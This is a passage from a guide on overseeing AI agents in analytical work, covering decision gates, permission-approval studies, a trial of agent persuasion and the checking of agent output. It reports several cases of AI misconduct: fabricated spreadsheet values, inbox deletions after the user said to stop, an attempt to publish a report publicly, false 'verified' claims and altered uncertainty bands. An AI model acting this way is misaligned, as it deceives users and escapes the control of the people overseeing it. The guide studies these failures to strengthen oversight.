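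Some of the freelancers chose to use AI tools. Those who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who handed it the whole task were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. About a quarter of the recorded workflows involved AI, and three quarters of those used it for single steps, so these percentages rest on only roughly nine single-step workflows and three whole-task ones. People with less expertise may also have been more likely to hand over the whole task.

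A stronger reason to split the work is that errors are easier to see near their source. One agent could not read scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Anyone comparing three rows with the bills would have caught this. The invented amounts would look like any others in a chart based on the spreadsheet.

When the pieces of work are alike, Anthropic recommends running two or three, correcting the instructions and then running the rest. The analyst might have the agent join two years of records before it attempts all ten.

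### A brief for the fund analysis

The analyst's brief could fit on one page:

> Find out whether this fund can absorb larger client orders than in 2015. The answer will go into advice to clients. Estimate the average yearly growth in trading volume from 2015 to 2024, with a 95% confidence interval, or report that the records are not sufficient to do so. We have already decided to measure volume in dollars, because clients place orders in dollars. Work on a copy of the records, and check that yearly totals match the originals. You can decide how to join the files, organise the code and draw the charts without asking. Do not decide alone whether to drop any trading days, or whether to fit the trend to raw values or logarithms. If another choice could move the estimate by more than one percentage point a year, run both versions and report them. At gate 1, before estimating any trend, show the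 analyst the yearly totals, the 20 most extreme days and the options for each reserved choice, then wait for a written answer. At gate 2, before drafting, show the estimate from the agreed method, then the estimates from the alternatives. The analyst decides what they mean. At gate 3, before anything leaves the project folder, the analyst reads the final text and approves or rejects it.

Gate 1 comes before the trend so that the analyst can't choose, even unconsciously, the treatment of extreme days that gives the more pleasing answer. The agent still runs the alternatives, but after the analyst has committed to a main method. The brief has no gate after joining the files, because checking that the totals match can show whether that step worked.

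### Making a gate bind

An agent may not follow an instruction just because it is in the brief. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

Anthropic distinguishes written instructions, which Claude might not follow, from hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at fixed points. A hook could block any command that writes to the results folder until a file with the analyst's answers exists. Another kind of hook keeps the agent from finishing until a check passes, but Claude Code overrides it after eight blocks in a row. It is simpler to end the session at the gate and start the next piece of work in a new one, or to withhold something the agent needs,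 such as the password for publishing.

Pochampally replied to agents' questions with the same approval each time and watched what they did next. After simple requests for permission, the agent went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. After questions about timing, it went ahead in only a third of cases, since "yes" does not answer "now or later?" A gate should therefore present the options so that a short answer is enough to choose between them.

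A refusal should also make clear how much it rules out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, points out that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies a request. It recommends that tools let people choose whether to refuse one action, such as reading a password file, or every action that needs the password. If the analyst rejects a rule for dropping extreme days, the agent might cap the values for those days instead, unless the analyst says they must stay as recorded.

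### The HLER experiment

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested binding gates on complete research projects. They built HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), a system of specialised agents that takes a study from raw data to a draft paper. It makes three commitments:

- Language models do only the reasoning, such as proposing hypotheses, criticising the study design and interpreting results.
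- Deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input, prepares the data and calculates the estimates.
- People decide at three gates: which question to study, whether to accept the identification strategy (the argument that the data can show a cause and not just a correlation), and whether to publish.

As in the analyst's brief, the early decision points come before the results. The person chooses the question before seeing any estimates and rules on the identification strategy before seeing the final estimates.

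The comparison system used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same prompts for shared reasoning tasks, but the model wrote its own code for the data and estimates, and no gates stopped it between stages. Each system ran 25 times on each of four datasets, for 200 runs: UK Biobank, two Chinese household surveys and a population register from the Qing dynasty. Another 80 runs tested all four combinations of having or lacking the gates and the deterministic code. Three expert reviewers judged all 280 runs.

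| Result in the 200 main runs | HLER | Unconstrained system |
|---|---|---|
| Critical failure | 16% | 72% |
| Question feasible with the data | 83% | 37% |
| Credible identification strategy | 65% | 31% |
| Text consistent with the results | 78% | 29% |

The gap was widest for the Qing register, where 88% of unconstrained runs failed, compared with 16% of HLER runs. The register is also by far the least familiar of the four datasets in published research, which suggests that such constraints matter most when a model's training data included little similar material. With only four datasets, this is only a plausible guess.

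The fall from 72% to 16% cannot be credited to human gates, because HLER also took the data work away from the model. The additional 80 runs, on the two household surveys, separate the changes:

| Failures | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic code | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

With deterministic code in place, there were three fewer failures in 20 runs when gates were added, which could easily be chance. Across the whole table, runs with gates had eight fewer failures than runs without them, and runs with deterministic code had twelve fewer than runs with the model's code. Both changes probably helped, but the code may have helped more. In the main experiment, the gated system also had approval agents that the unconstrained one lacked, so people may not account for all of the gates' benefit.

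The scoring also favoured gates, because Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if a person found a serious flaw and refused to publish. In one such run, the system compared rural people who had gained health insurance with city dwellers who had not. The two groups' health had been diverging before the insurance began, which undermined the comparison. Early drafts understated this problem, but a person rejected the study at the publication gate.

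Stopping that paper was right, but by this measure a gatekeeper who rejected everything would have a failure rate of zero, and the unconstrained system had no way to reject anything. The reviewers found no credible identification strategy in 35% of HLER runs, more than twice the headline failure rate. HLER was therefore better at keeping bad studies from publication than at producing good ones.

Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long the gatekeepers spent on each decision, what they read or whether two of them would have agreed. The experiment supports putting gates at these three points, but it does not show how much attention gatekeepers must give each decision for the gates to work.

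They do offer a model of how to divide attention between a gate at one stage and general oversight of the whole project. The best share for the gate is

λ = (1/A) × ln(χnA / Z)

Here n is the number of candidate results the agent generates at that stage, A is how productive attention is at the gate, Z is how productive it is in general oversight, and χ rises as the candidates become more alike in quality. With illustrative values of A = 4, Z = 2 and χ = 2, the best share of the person's attention to spend at the gate is 35% for a stage with one candidate and 75% for a stage with five. When χnA is no larger than Z, the best share is zero and the stage needs no gate. Nobody has estimated these quantities for real projects, so the formula is useful mainly for its general implication that gates are worth more where the agent generates many options.

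### Five minutes of steering

A gate can also be a chance to change direction. Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to improve the training of a small language model. The agent worked alone for about eight hours, and 45 of the 50 planned experiments ran. After each one, it kept or discarded the change according to a score for how often the trained model agreed with a set of preferred answers. The agent's final version scored 0.492, below the 0.500 that an untrained model scores by definition.

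A researcher then spent about five minutes in a conversation with the same model, asking it to review the experiments and propose something new, and briefly checking its suggestions. The model proposed training a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, and using only the clearest examples. The two resulting versions scored 0.628 and 0.648.

Prolific then had 305 people make 1,507 blind comparisons between answers from the versions. The two versions from the autonomous run beat the untrained model in about 52% of comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. The two from the conversation won 66% and 60%. The highest-scoring version did not come first in the people's overall ranking, so the score only roughly reflected their preferences.

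The researcher contributed no technical idea. After its tenth experiment, the agent had noted LoRA as worth trying but had never returned to it. Prolific acknowledges that a scheduled prompt to review the whole project might have worked just as well without a person. It did not test this or vary the wording of the researcher's request. The test covered one run, one model and one task, and Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has an interest in showing that human input is valuable. An easy way to apply the result in a brief is to add a checkpoint after a fixed number of experiments, where the agent must list what it has not tried and a person decides whether to continue.

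### A few gates or approval of every action

Many agent tools can instead ask the user to approve each action. This gives the user little time to consider each one, although it looks like more control. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, approving an analysis with 300 actions would take 40 minutes, but no single approval would be long enough to think about how to treat extreme days. Three ten-minute gates would take 30 minutes in total.

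Approving every action can work over short periods. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about actions that went too far, they approved 133 out of 199. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered. Yan recruited part of this group later, so the comparison is not fully random. But it shows the weakness of only requiring the agent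 to ask, which postpones the decision until the agent makes a specific, reasonable-looking request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission prompts. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

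In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. This may be because people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. The figures don't prove this, because most commands are harmless and users may reject a plan just to ask for a change. Anthropic also published the figures to promote the automatic check, and its testers were not risking projects of their own.

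The wording of the prompts probably explains part of the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of what each action would do, while permission prompts for coding agents often show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run setup.py, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

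Better wording would not solve the problem for judgement calls. The analyst receives the line of code that drops extreme days as part of a request to run a script, and running scripts is permitted. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents can stay within all their permissions and still go beyond the task.

With only a few gates, an agent works for long stretches with nobody watching. An agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check stopped it, but a gate after the analysis would have come too late to do so.

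| | Approval of every action | A few binding gates |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in attention | Seconds at a time, with constant interruptions | Minutes at a time, plus preparation |
| What the person sees | One command, often without its effect | Options, evidence and consequences |
| Typical failure | The person approves out of habit or switches the prompts off | The agent does harm, or makes an unlisted choice, between gates |
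| Best suited to | Short tasks with hard-to-reverse actions | Long tasks in which a few choices determine the result |

The analyst can combine the two by giving the small decisions to software. The agent can work on a copy of the records, with no way to send anything out and an automatic check on its commands, while the analyst attends only to the three gates. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. At an important gate, the analyst should therefore open the list of extreme days instead of relying on the agent's description.

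## Making judgement calls when the agent has a preference

A decision gate lets a person choose, but the agent that sets out the options may also argue for one of them. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026). Fifty professional analysts worked with an agent that argued honestly for positions the researchers had picked by coin flip. The analysts chose the agent's side in 86% of the analytical decisions.

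### The cooperative and its four decisions

Each participant acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. About 40% of members had chosen to enrol. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. The board considered the service worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, but had not said how to measure productivity.

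The analysts used Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, on synthetic data about the farms. They submitted an estimate of the service's effect, a confidence interval and a recommendation. To get there they had to make four decisions, and Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, gives the two options for each:

| Decision | Options | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Whether land or money is the scarcer resource |
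| How to compare farms | Levels adjustment (compare outcomes, allowing for known differences between farms), or difference-in-differences (compare how much each group changed) | Whether an earlier gap between the groups would have lasted |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | Whether the board is asking if the service helped its users or would help everyone |
| How to weight farms | Each farm equally, or by production | Whether the typical member or the total harvest matters more |

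For each of these decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers secretly instructed the agent to treat that option as its own view, raise it at the relevant point and make the strongest case the data allowed. They forbade it to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and let it change its view if the evidence clearly pointed the other way. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's views had been assigned, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial.

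Coin flips decided which option the agent favoured, so its preference could not depend on which option was better or which one an analyst already preferred. If analysts chose an option much more often when the agent favoured it, the agent's preference was the reason.

### How the choices can cross the threshold

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on these decisions. Suppose that, after allowing for soil and farm size, enrolled farms had yields per hectare 2% above the others before the service began and 7% above them afterwards. Difference-in-differences subtracts the earlier gap and gives an effect of 5%. That is right if the earlier gap came from a lasting advantage, such as better managers. If it came from one lucky harvest, it would have disappeared anyway, and the levels estimate of 7% is closer to the truth.

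The table starts from the 5% estimate, which covers enrolled farms and counts each farm equally, and changes one decision at a time.

| Change to the analysis | Further assumption | Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7% − 2% | 5.0% |
| Use levels adjustment | | 7% | 7.0% |
| Weight by production | Small farms gain 6% and grow 40% of the crop; large farms gain 1% and grow 60% | 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 1% | 3.0% |
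| Cover the full membership | The 60% of members who did not enrol would gain 1% | 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% | 2.6% |
| Measure yield per unit of cost | Following the advice raises costs by 3% | 1.05 ÷ 1.03 − 1 | 1.9% |

The first analysis supports a rollout, but changing only the measure of productivity gives a result that supports discontinuing the service. Changes can also offset each other, as when levels adjustment combined with yield per unit of cost gives 3.9%, which is inside the board's range. None of the calculations contains a mistake, so checking the code would not help the analyst choose between them.

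### How much the agent's side mattered

The agreement rate was highest for what to measure (92%) and how to weight the farms (90%), followed by the comparison method (82%) and which farms to cover (81%). These figures come from 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, which adds that each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points.

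An analyst who ignored the agent completely would still match a randomly chosen side half the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore measured the agent's effect as a difference between two shares:

effect = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

If analysts follow the agent 86% of the time whether or not it favours A, they choose A 86% of the time when it does and 14% when it does not. The effect is then 72 percentage points, which is what the researchers found (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). Assuming that nobody went against the agent on purpose, its preference determined about 72% of the analytical decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice either way, and half of those choices happened to match the agent's preference.

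The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller. When the agent favoured a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the service. The estimated effect was 17 points, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). By that stage the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, so they had less to decide.

But the agent had already influenced the estimate. Its choices in the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but the explanation is plausible. A client worried about an agent's influence on the recommendation should therefore look mainly at the choices behind the estimate.

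In 38 cases, the analyst had already taken a side before the agent gave its view. Analysts switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed, a difference the researchers put at 53 points. Because the coin determined whether the agent disagreed, this difference is also good evidence that the agent influenced the analysts, but 38 cases are too few to measure that influence precisely.

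### Whether the analysts were wrong to agree

Taking the agent's side was not an error, because both options were defensible and the agent gave honest reasons. The agent also gave its view first on 77% of the decisions, when many analysts probably had no opinion yet. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Accepting a sound argument in that position is sensible and saves time.

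Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) summarises a broader case for deference, from an essay by the law professor Thomas Smith about machines whose advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgement. Smith accepts that following such advice is often rational, but thinks that doing so throughout a career may erode the abilities that human control depends on. In the trial, a coin toss determined the agent's advice, so it was no better than the alternative, but the analysts had no way of knowing that. They could see that the agent wrote good code, but that was weak evidence that it knew what the board wanted.

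The result is worrying because the analysts mostly heard one side. Anyone who weighed the best arguments for both options would reach the same conclusion however the coin landed. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and on 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Two defensible options also rarely suit a particular client equally well. A cooperative short of land should probably care about yield per hectare, and one short of cash about yield per unit of cost. In a real project, the analyst could ask the board whether land or cash was short, but an analyst who accepts the agent's argument straight away may never realise they should ask.

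After the task, the researchers asked the 50 analysts to justify each choice without looking back at the conversation. 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Most remembered their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

These answers are easy to over-interpret. The researchers had asked why the analysts preferred one option to the other, and an argument is a proper answer to that question, wherever it came from. Some of the agent's points were probably standard ones an expert would have made anyway, though this does not explain the nearly identical wording. Still, a reader could not have told from the answers, or from the analysts' confidence, how much the agent had contributed. Analysts who followed the agent on all four analytical decisions rated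 their confidence at 71 out of 100 on average, and those who departed from it at least once rated theirs at 73.

People also fail to notice such influence when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers changed the listing prices that estate agents saw. The estate agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, relied on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their own judgement.

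Finding an AI adviser helpful does not protect users from being steered. In a September 2026 experiment with 233 people, researchers gave some AI advisers a hidden aim of steering users towards a worse option, such as buying an overpriced subscription or avoiding a friend after an argument. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), this shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points in financial scenarios and 20 in emotional ones, yet at least three quarters of users still called the advisers helpful. The analysts at Greenfields had even less chance of noticing a problem, because neither of their options was wrong, whereas the users in the experiment had a better option to find.

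Expertise may protect people better against errors than against one-sided advice. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a study of 20 professionals who did the same data-science assessment with an agent. Those who delegated more got further but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often slowed down to split up the task and examine the agent's output. But IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that in the cooperative trial, neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. That trial had only 50 people, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from experience. Still, the contrast makes sense, because checking an analysis for errors does not reveal that someone else would have chosen a different, equally valid one.

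### The analysts who worked without the agent

Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. Reviewers who did not know which reports had involved the agent found serious flaws in method or code in six of their 11 reports (55%), compared with three of the 50 reports (6%) from analysts who had used it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, even with so few people. But the 11 had chosen to work without AI. They may have made more errors because they were less skilled, less interested in the task or less used to modern tools. So the comparison is weak evidence that the agent prevented mistakes, though it very likely caught some.

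Having an agent write and test the code would likely improve accuracy, but this would not be a reason to accept the agent's preferences. An analyst could delegate that work and still decide independently what to measure.

Another limitation is that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan beforehand stops researchers from choosing an analysis because it favours the result they want, so registering late offers less protection. This matters little for the main result, a 72-point effect that no reasonable change of method would remove, but it is more reason to be cautious about the borderline result for the recommendation.

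The task was also artificial, with one set of synthetic data and no farm that would gain or lose from the answer. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' professional experience. A scientist who has argued about a measure for 20 years would probably be harder to persuade than someone new to Greenfields. The agent was told to take sides, which most people's agents are not. On the other hand, it openly raised each decision. In ordinary work, an agent may write the code that makes the choice without giving the person an argument to resist.

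### When many analysts use the same model

If many analysts defer to the same model, its preferences can spread through a whole field. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it any views, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In the trial, the coin flips spread the analysts across both sides. Without the coin flips, nearly every analyst would have heard the case for the same side.

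Suppose ten analysts face a choice that splits experts evenly. If they decide independently, the chance that at least eight of them choose the same option is about 11%. If they all use the same agent, which prefers one option, and each follows it 86% of the time, the chance is about 85%. A reader of eight or more matching reports might take them as independent confirmation, even though most of the agreement came from one model.

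This calculation uses the agreement rate for an agent that argued its case. The rate for an ordinary agent could be lower, or higher if the agent makes the choice silently. False agreement is a real danger in either case. IT之家 reports that the researchers also see a threat to the independence of AI safety reviews, since safety researchers may consult the same models.

Using different models can help because, as Gao and Xiao found, model families have different stable preferences. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) also reports that when a prompt conveyed a researcher's prior belief, Claude Code mainly changed which countries it included, while OpenAI's Codex changed the statistical method and the control variables. The estimates hardly changed, yet Claude Code almost always described the evidence as supportive when told to do so. An organisation that compares only the numbers from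 two agents could therefore miss a slant in the written conclusions. Two models may also share a preference, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked without them.

### Writing down one's own view first

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents ask for the user's view before giving their own. A person can get the same effect with any agent by writing down a view before opening the conversation. The analyst with the fund records, who has yet to decide between raw values and logarithms, might write:

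> I would fit the trend to logarithms, because clients will read growth as a percentage. I would switch to raw values if a few very quiet days were driving the result.

The second sentence helps the analyst tell a relevant argument from one that merely sounds good. If the agent recommends raw values because the chart would be easier to read, the analyst can stick with logarithms. But the analyst has a reason to reconsider if the agent shows that three half-day sessions before public holidays account for most of the trend.

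The trial did not test this practice, because it did not randomly assign anyone to write down a view first. In the 38 cases where analysts had already taken a side, the agent's effect was 53 points, compared with 72 points across all the analytical decisions, which hints that the practice may reduce the agent's influence. But people who speak up early may just be more confident, and even they usually gave way when the agent disagreed.

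新智元 recounts a case Tamkin shared. An analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading background material and writing a detailed plan before giving it to Claude Code. The agent wrote the code, then argued for different options on two decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

Writing down a view is therefore not enough unless the person rereads it before agreeing to change course. General warnings may help even less, judging by the opinion-writing experiment that Fourie cites.

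### Asking for the best case on each side

The researchers also suggest that agents present the strongest argument for every option. Their results give some reason to think this would help. The agent persuaded most analysts whichever side the coin flip assigned it, so it could evidently make a persuasive case for both. But the trial did not include an agent that presented both cases, so its results don't show how much deference would fall.

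An agent that has just recommended logarithms may make a weak case for raw values and then rebut it. The fund analyst can avoid this by asking for each case in a separate session, where the agent has not seen the other. It also helps to ask what purpose each option suits and when it would be a poor choice. The analyst can then compare the answers with the project's purpose, which is to advise clients about larger orders, instead of judging which argument is better written.

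Turner, a data scientist, suggests telling the agent, in its file of standing instructions, to state its analytical choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Turner has not tested this.

A more precise question also reduces the influence of the agent's preferences. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tested this by giving GLM-5.2 the same medical data with one of two descriptions, which either fitted common beliefs about a health risk or went against them. With a loosely worded question, the rate at which the agent reached a given conclusion differed by 88 percentage points between the two descriptions. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt told the agent to estimate the total causal effect, and to 54 when it also pointed out which variables recorded events after the exposure, since adjusting for these can hide part of the effect.

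That experiment measured the agent's bias, not how much a person defers to the agent. More than half of the gap remained, and Miao and colleagues likewise found that agents with opposing beliefs still reached different results after the researchers fixed the quantity to estimate. So a precise question reduces the problem, but the person still has choices to examine.

### Running the analysis both ways

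Running both versions shows whether a choice matters. If logarithms and raw values lead to the same advice for the fund's clients, the analyst can accept the agent's preference and move on. If the advice differs, the analyst has to choose deliberately and tell the clients that the advice depends on that choice.

In the study by Miao and colleagues, one agent took about 15 minutes and $1.68 to explore 100 models and report a result. At that price, separate runs for all 16 combinations of the cooperative's four decisions would cost about $27, while a team of human analysts might need weeks to do the same work.

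Miao and colleagues also propose judging a reported result by its m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme. If four of 100 sampled analyses show growth at least as high as the fund analyst's estimate, the m-value is 0.04. The estimate might still be right, but the analyst should be able to defend the unusual choice of methods behind it. When Miao and colleagues applied this measure to human teams studying immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%.

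The method uses agents to sample the alternatives, so an option that a model rarely suggests could be missing from the comparison. The person should add any options the agent leaves out, perhaps after asking a colleague or checking how earlier papers measured the same thing.

Researchers have thus tested rerunning as a way to find influential choices. The trial did not test whether seeing both results makes people less likely to defer. There is also a new temptation, because someone who sees two estimates can pick the more convenient one. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains the statistical problem. A p-value has its usual meaning only if the choice of analysis did not depend on the data. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and an agent tests it separately on teenagers and adults. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the agent reports whichever comes out significant,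 the chance of a false finding is

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

Researchers can at least replay an agent's selection process, unlike a person's, and study how selection affects the result. In everyday work, it is simpler to commit to a main version first, as the fund analyst does at gate 1.

### Making room for disagreement

Organisations can make it easier to disagree with an agent. Smith points out that some institutions require reasons only from people who depart from a recommendation. This makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, which a manager can correct by asking for reasons in both cases. KIberblick reports that the researchers also want teams to agree which decisions need a person's own judgement, and to set aside time for them.

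A team can also measure how much it defers to its agents. Before each of 20 low-stakes judgement calls, a colleague could flip a coin to pick an option and instruct the analyst's agent to argue for it. If the agent had no influence, the analyst would choose the coin's option about ten times, and the chance of choosing it 15 or more times would be about 2%. People who know about the test will probably be more careful than usual, so a high count would suggest that they defer at least as much in their ordinary work.

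## Checking work the agent has done

Two versions of an analysis can agree and still contain the same mistake, so someone still has to check whether the work is right. An agent's work tends to look finished even when it is wrong. In March 2026, the physicist Matthew Schwartz published an account of supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation, which describes how much checking such work can need.

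### A calculation the supervisor could check

Schwartz, a professor at Harvard, chose the kind of project he would give a second-year graduate student. The methods were established, and he was confident he could do the calculation himself, so he could check every step. When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles, and physicists describe its shape with a number called the C-parameter. At one point in the distribution of that number, the Sudakov shoulder, the usual approximations fail. The project was to correct the prediction there.

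He allowed himself only text prompts and never edited a file or pasted in his own calculations, though he could paste in work from other models. Every leading model failed when asked for the whole paper in a single prompt. He then had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each propose a plan, and merged the plans into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude kept a separate notes file for each task, so it could look up earlier results instead of relying on a long conversation.

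After three days, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. It looked professional, but getting the results right took about another week. The whole project took two weeks and more than 110 drafts.

Schwartz estimates that the paper would have taken one to two years with a student, or three to five months if he had worked alone without AI. By the second estimate, he worked roughly six to eleven times as fast with AI. These are one expert's estimates for a problem he picked to suit the experiment, and Anthropic published the account.

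### What went wrong and what it took to notice

Finding some of the errors required no knowledge of physics. Claude said it was ready for the second stage after finishing 7 of the first stage's 14 tasks, which Schwartz could see by counting. When he asked it to verify that its formulas agreed with simpler known results, it wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. Anyone could have caught this by comparing the documents with the paper. Claude often wrote "verified" without checking, and standing instructions against this helped only a little.

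To find the altered uncertainty band, a reviewer had to know the field's standard methods and check how Claude had made the band. The band shows how far a prediction moves when physicists vary certain arbitrary scales in the calculation. Schwartz had asked for hard, jet and soft variations. Claude decided that the hard variations were too large and dropped them, then adjusted the curve to smooth it. The plot looked just as a physicist would hope, and when asked to look for remaining mistakes, Claude had reported none.

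The error in the central factorization formula was even harder to find. Such a formula splits a prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately, such as the original collision, the narrow jets of particles and the low-energy radiation around them. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it, and every later result depended on it. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz missed the error at first. He spent hours confirming that the treatment of the jets was wrong. He then sent Claude a correction of two short sentences, telling it "Your collinear sector is wrong" and asking it to derive the missing part from first principles. Claude corrected the formula and recalculated the results.

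Several smaller errors also required different kinds of knowledge:

| Error | How it came to light | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the draft differed from Claude's own notes | Schwartz told Claude to compare the draft with its notes, file by file | Almost none |
| Claude asserted that soft radiation changes the C-parameter in direct proportion | He thought the set-up looked wrong and asked for a fresh derivation | What a plausible set-up looks like |
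| The code used an oversimplified formula that agreed with a known special case automatically | Hours of debugging | Why that agreement proved nothing |
| Three models missed terms, including a constant with log(4π) | He went through the calculations himself | The standard convention for subtracting infinities |

Claude also did not identify which checks to run, so Schwartz named the standard ones in his field. One tests whether the physical prediction stays the same when an arbitrary scale changes, and another tests whether the new formula reproduces simpler calculations in the cases they cover. Each check exposed bugs. Once asked, Claude needed about five minutes per check, while a student who didn't know the method might have needed two weeks.

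### Why people miss errors in finished work

Schwartz had decades of experience and read every step. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, by Ma, Iqbal and colleagues, shows what can happen when people have less experience or read less closely. Its 20 participants were data scientists, designers, product managers and engineers at a large technology company, who thought aloud as they worked with an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave their jobs. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to create a substitute for that information.

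Left to itself, the agent created labels from the same variables it then used for prediction. It might, for example, label people who work long hours as leavers and then "predict" leaving from their hours. This error is known as label leakage. Such a model can be more than 90% accurate because it only recovers the rule that produced the labels. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this error. None of the 11 noticed, although four were data science experts.

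The 13 people who delegated building the model completed 68% of the required work on average, compared with 27% for the six who steered the method themselves. They averaged 52% for validity, compared with 62%, but in such a small group a difference of that size could easily be chance. The evidence on understanding is stronger. The more involved people stayed, the better they could explain what they had built (a correlation of 0.73).

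The experts scrutinised the work more closely, so fewer of them finished. Only two of the eight produced a complete working analysis with example results, compared with six of the 12 novices. The company's original version of the task allowed several days, so the time limit probably made this trade-off harsher than it would be in a real project. One expert made little use of their expertise, handing everything to several agents and running out of time before reviewing the result.

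Asking the agent to check itself did not expose the leakage. One participant had agents criticise each other's work, and another asked the agent whether the prototype met all the requirements. Both completed 100% of the task but missed the error. Careful reading was not enough either. In a separate exercise without AI, most participants caught most of the errors visible in a report's text, but none caught the one that required comparing a sentence with a number. The report interpreted a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, as a meaningful negative correlation.

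*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines where people's checks of an agent's work fail. The researchers had 36 programmers complete short Python tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden defect. The defective code passed the checks provided, but the researchers had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the example would not.

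| What the programmer did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond what the task required | 65 |
| Examined a specific risk in the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Programmers fixed the defect in 26 of the 40 cases where they examined a specific risk and in 2 of the other 31. Stronger programmers may also choose better tests, so the choice of test may not explain the whole gap. Programmers' confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect.

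### Code that passes its tests

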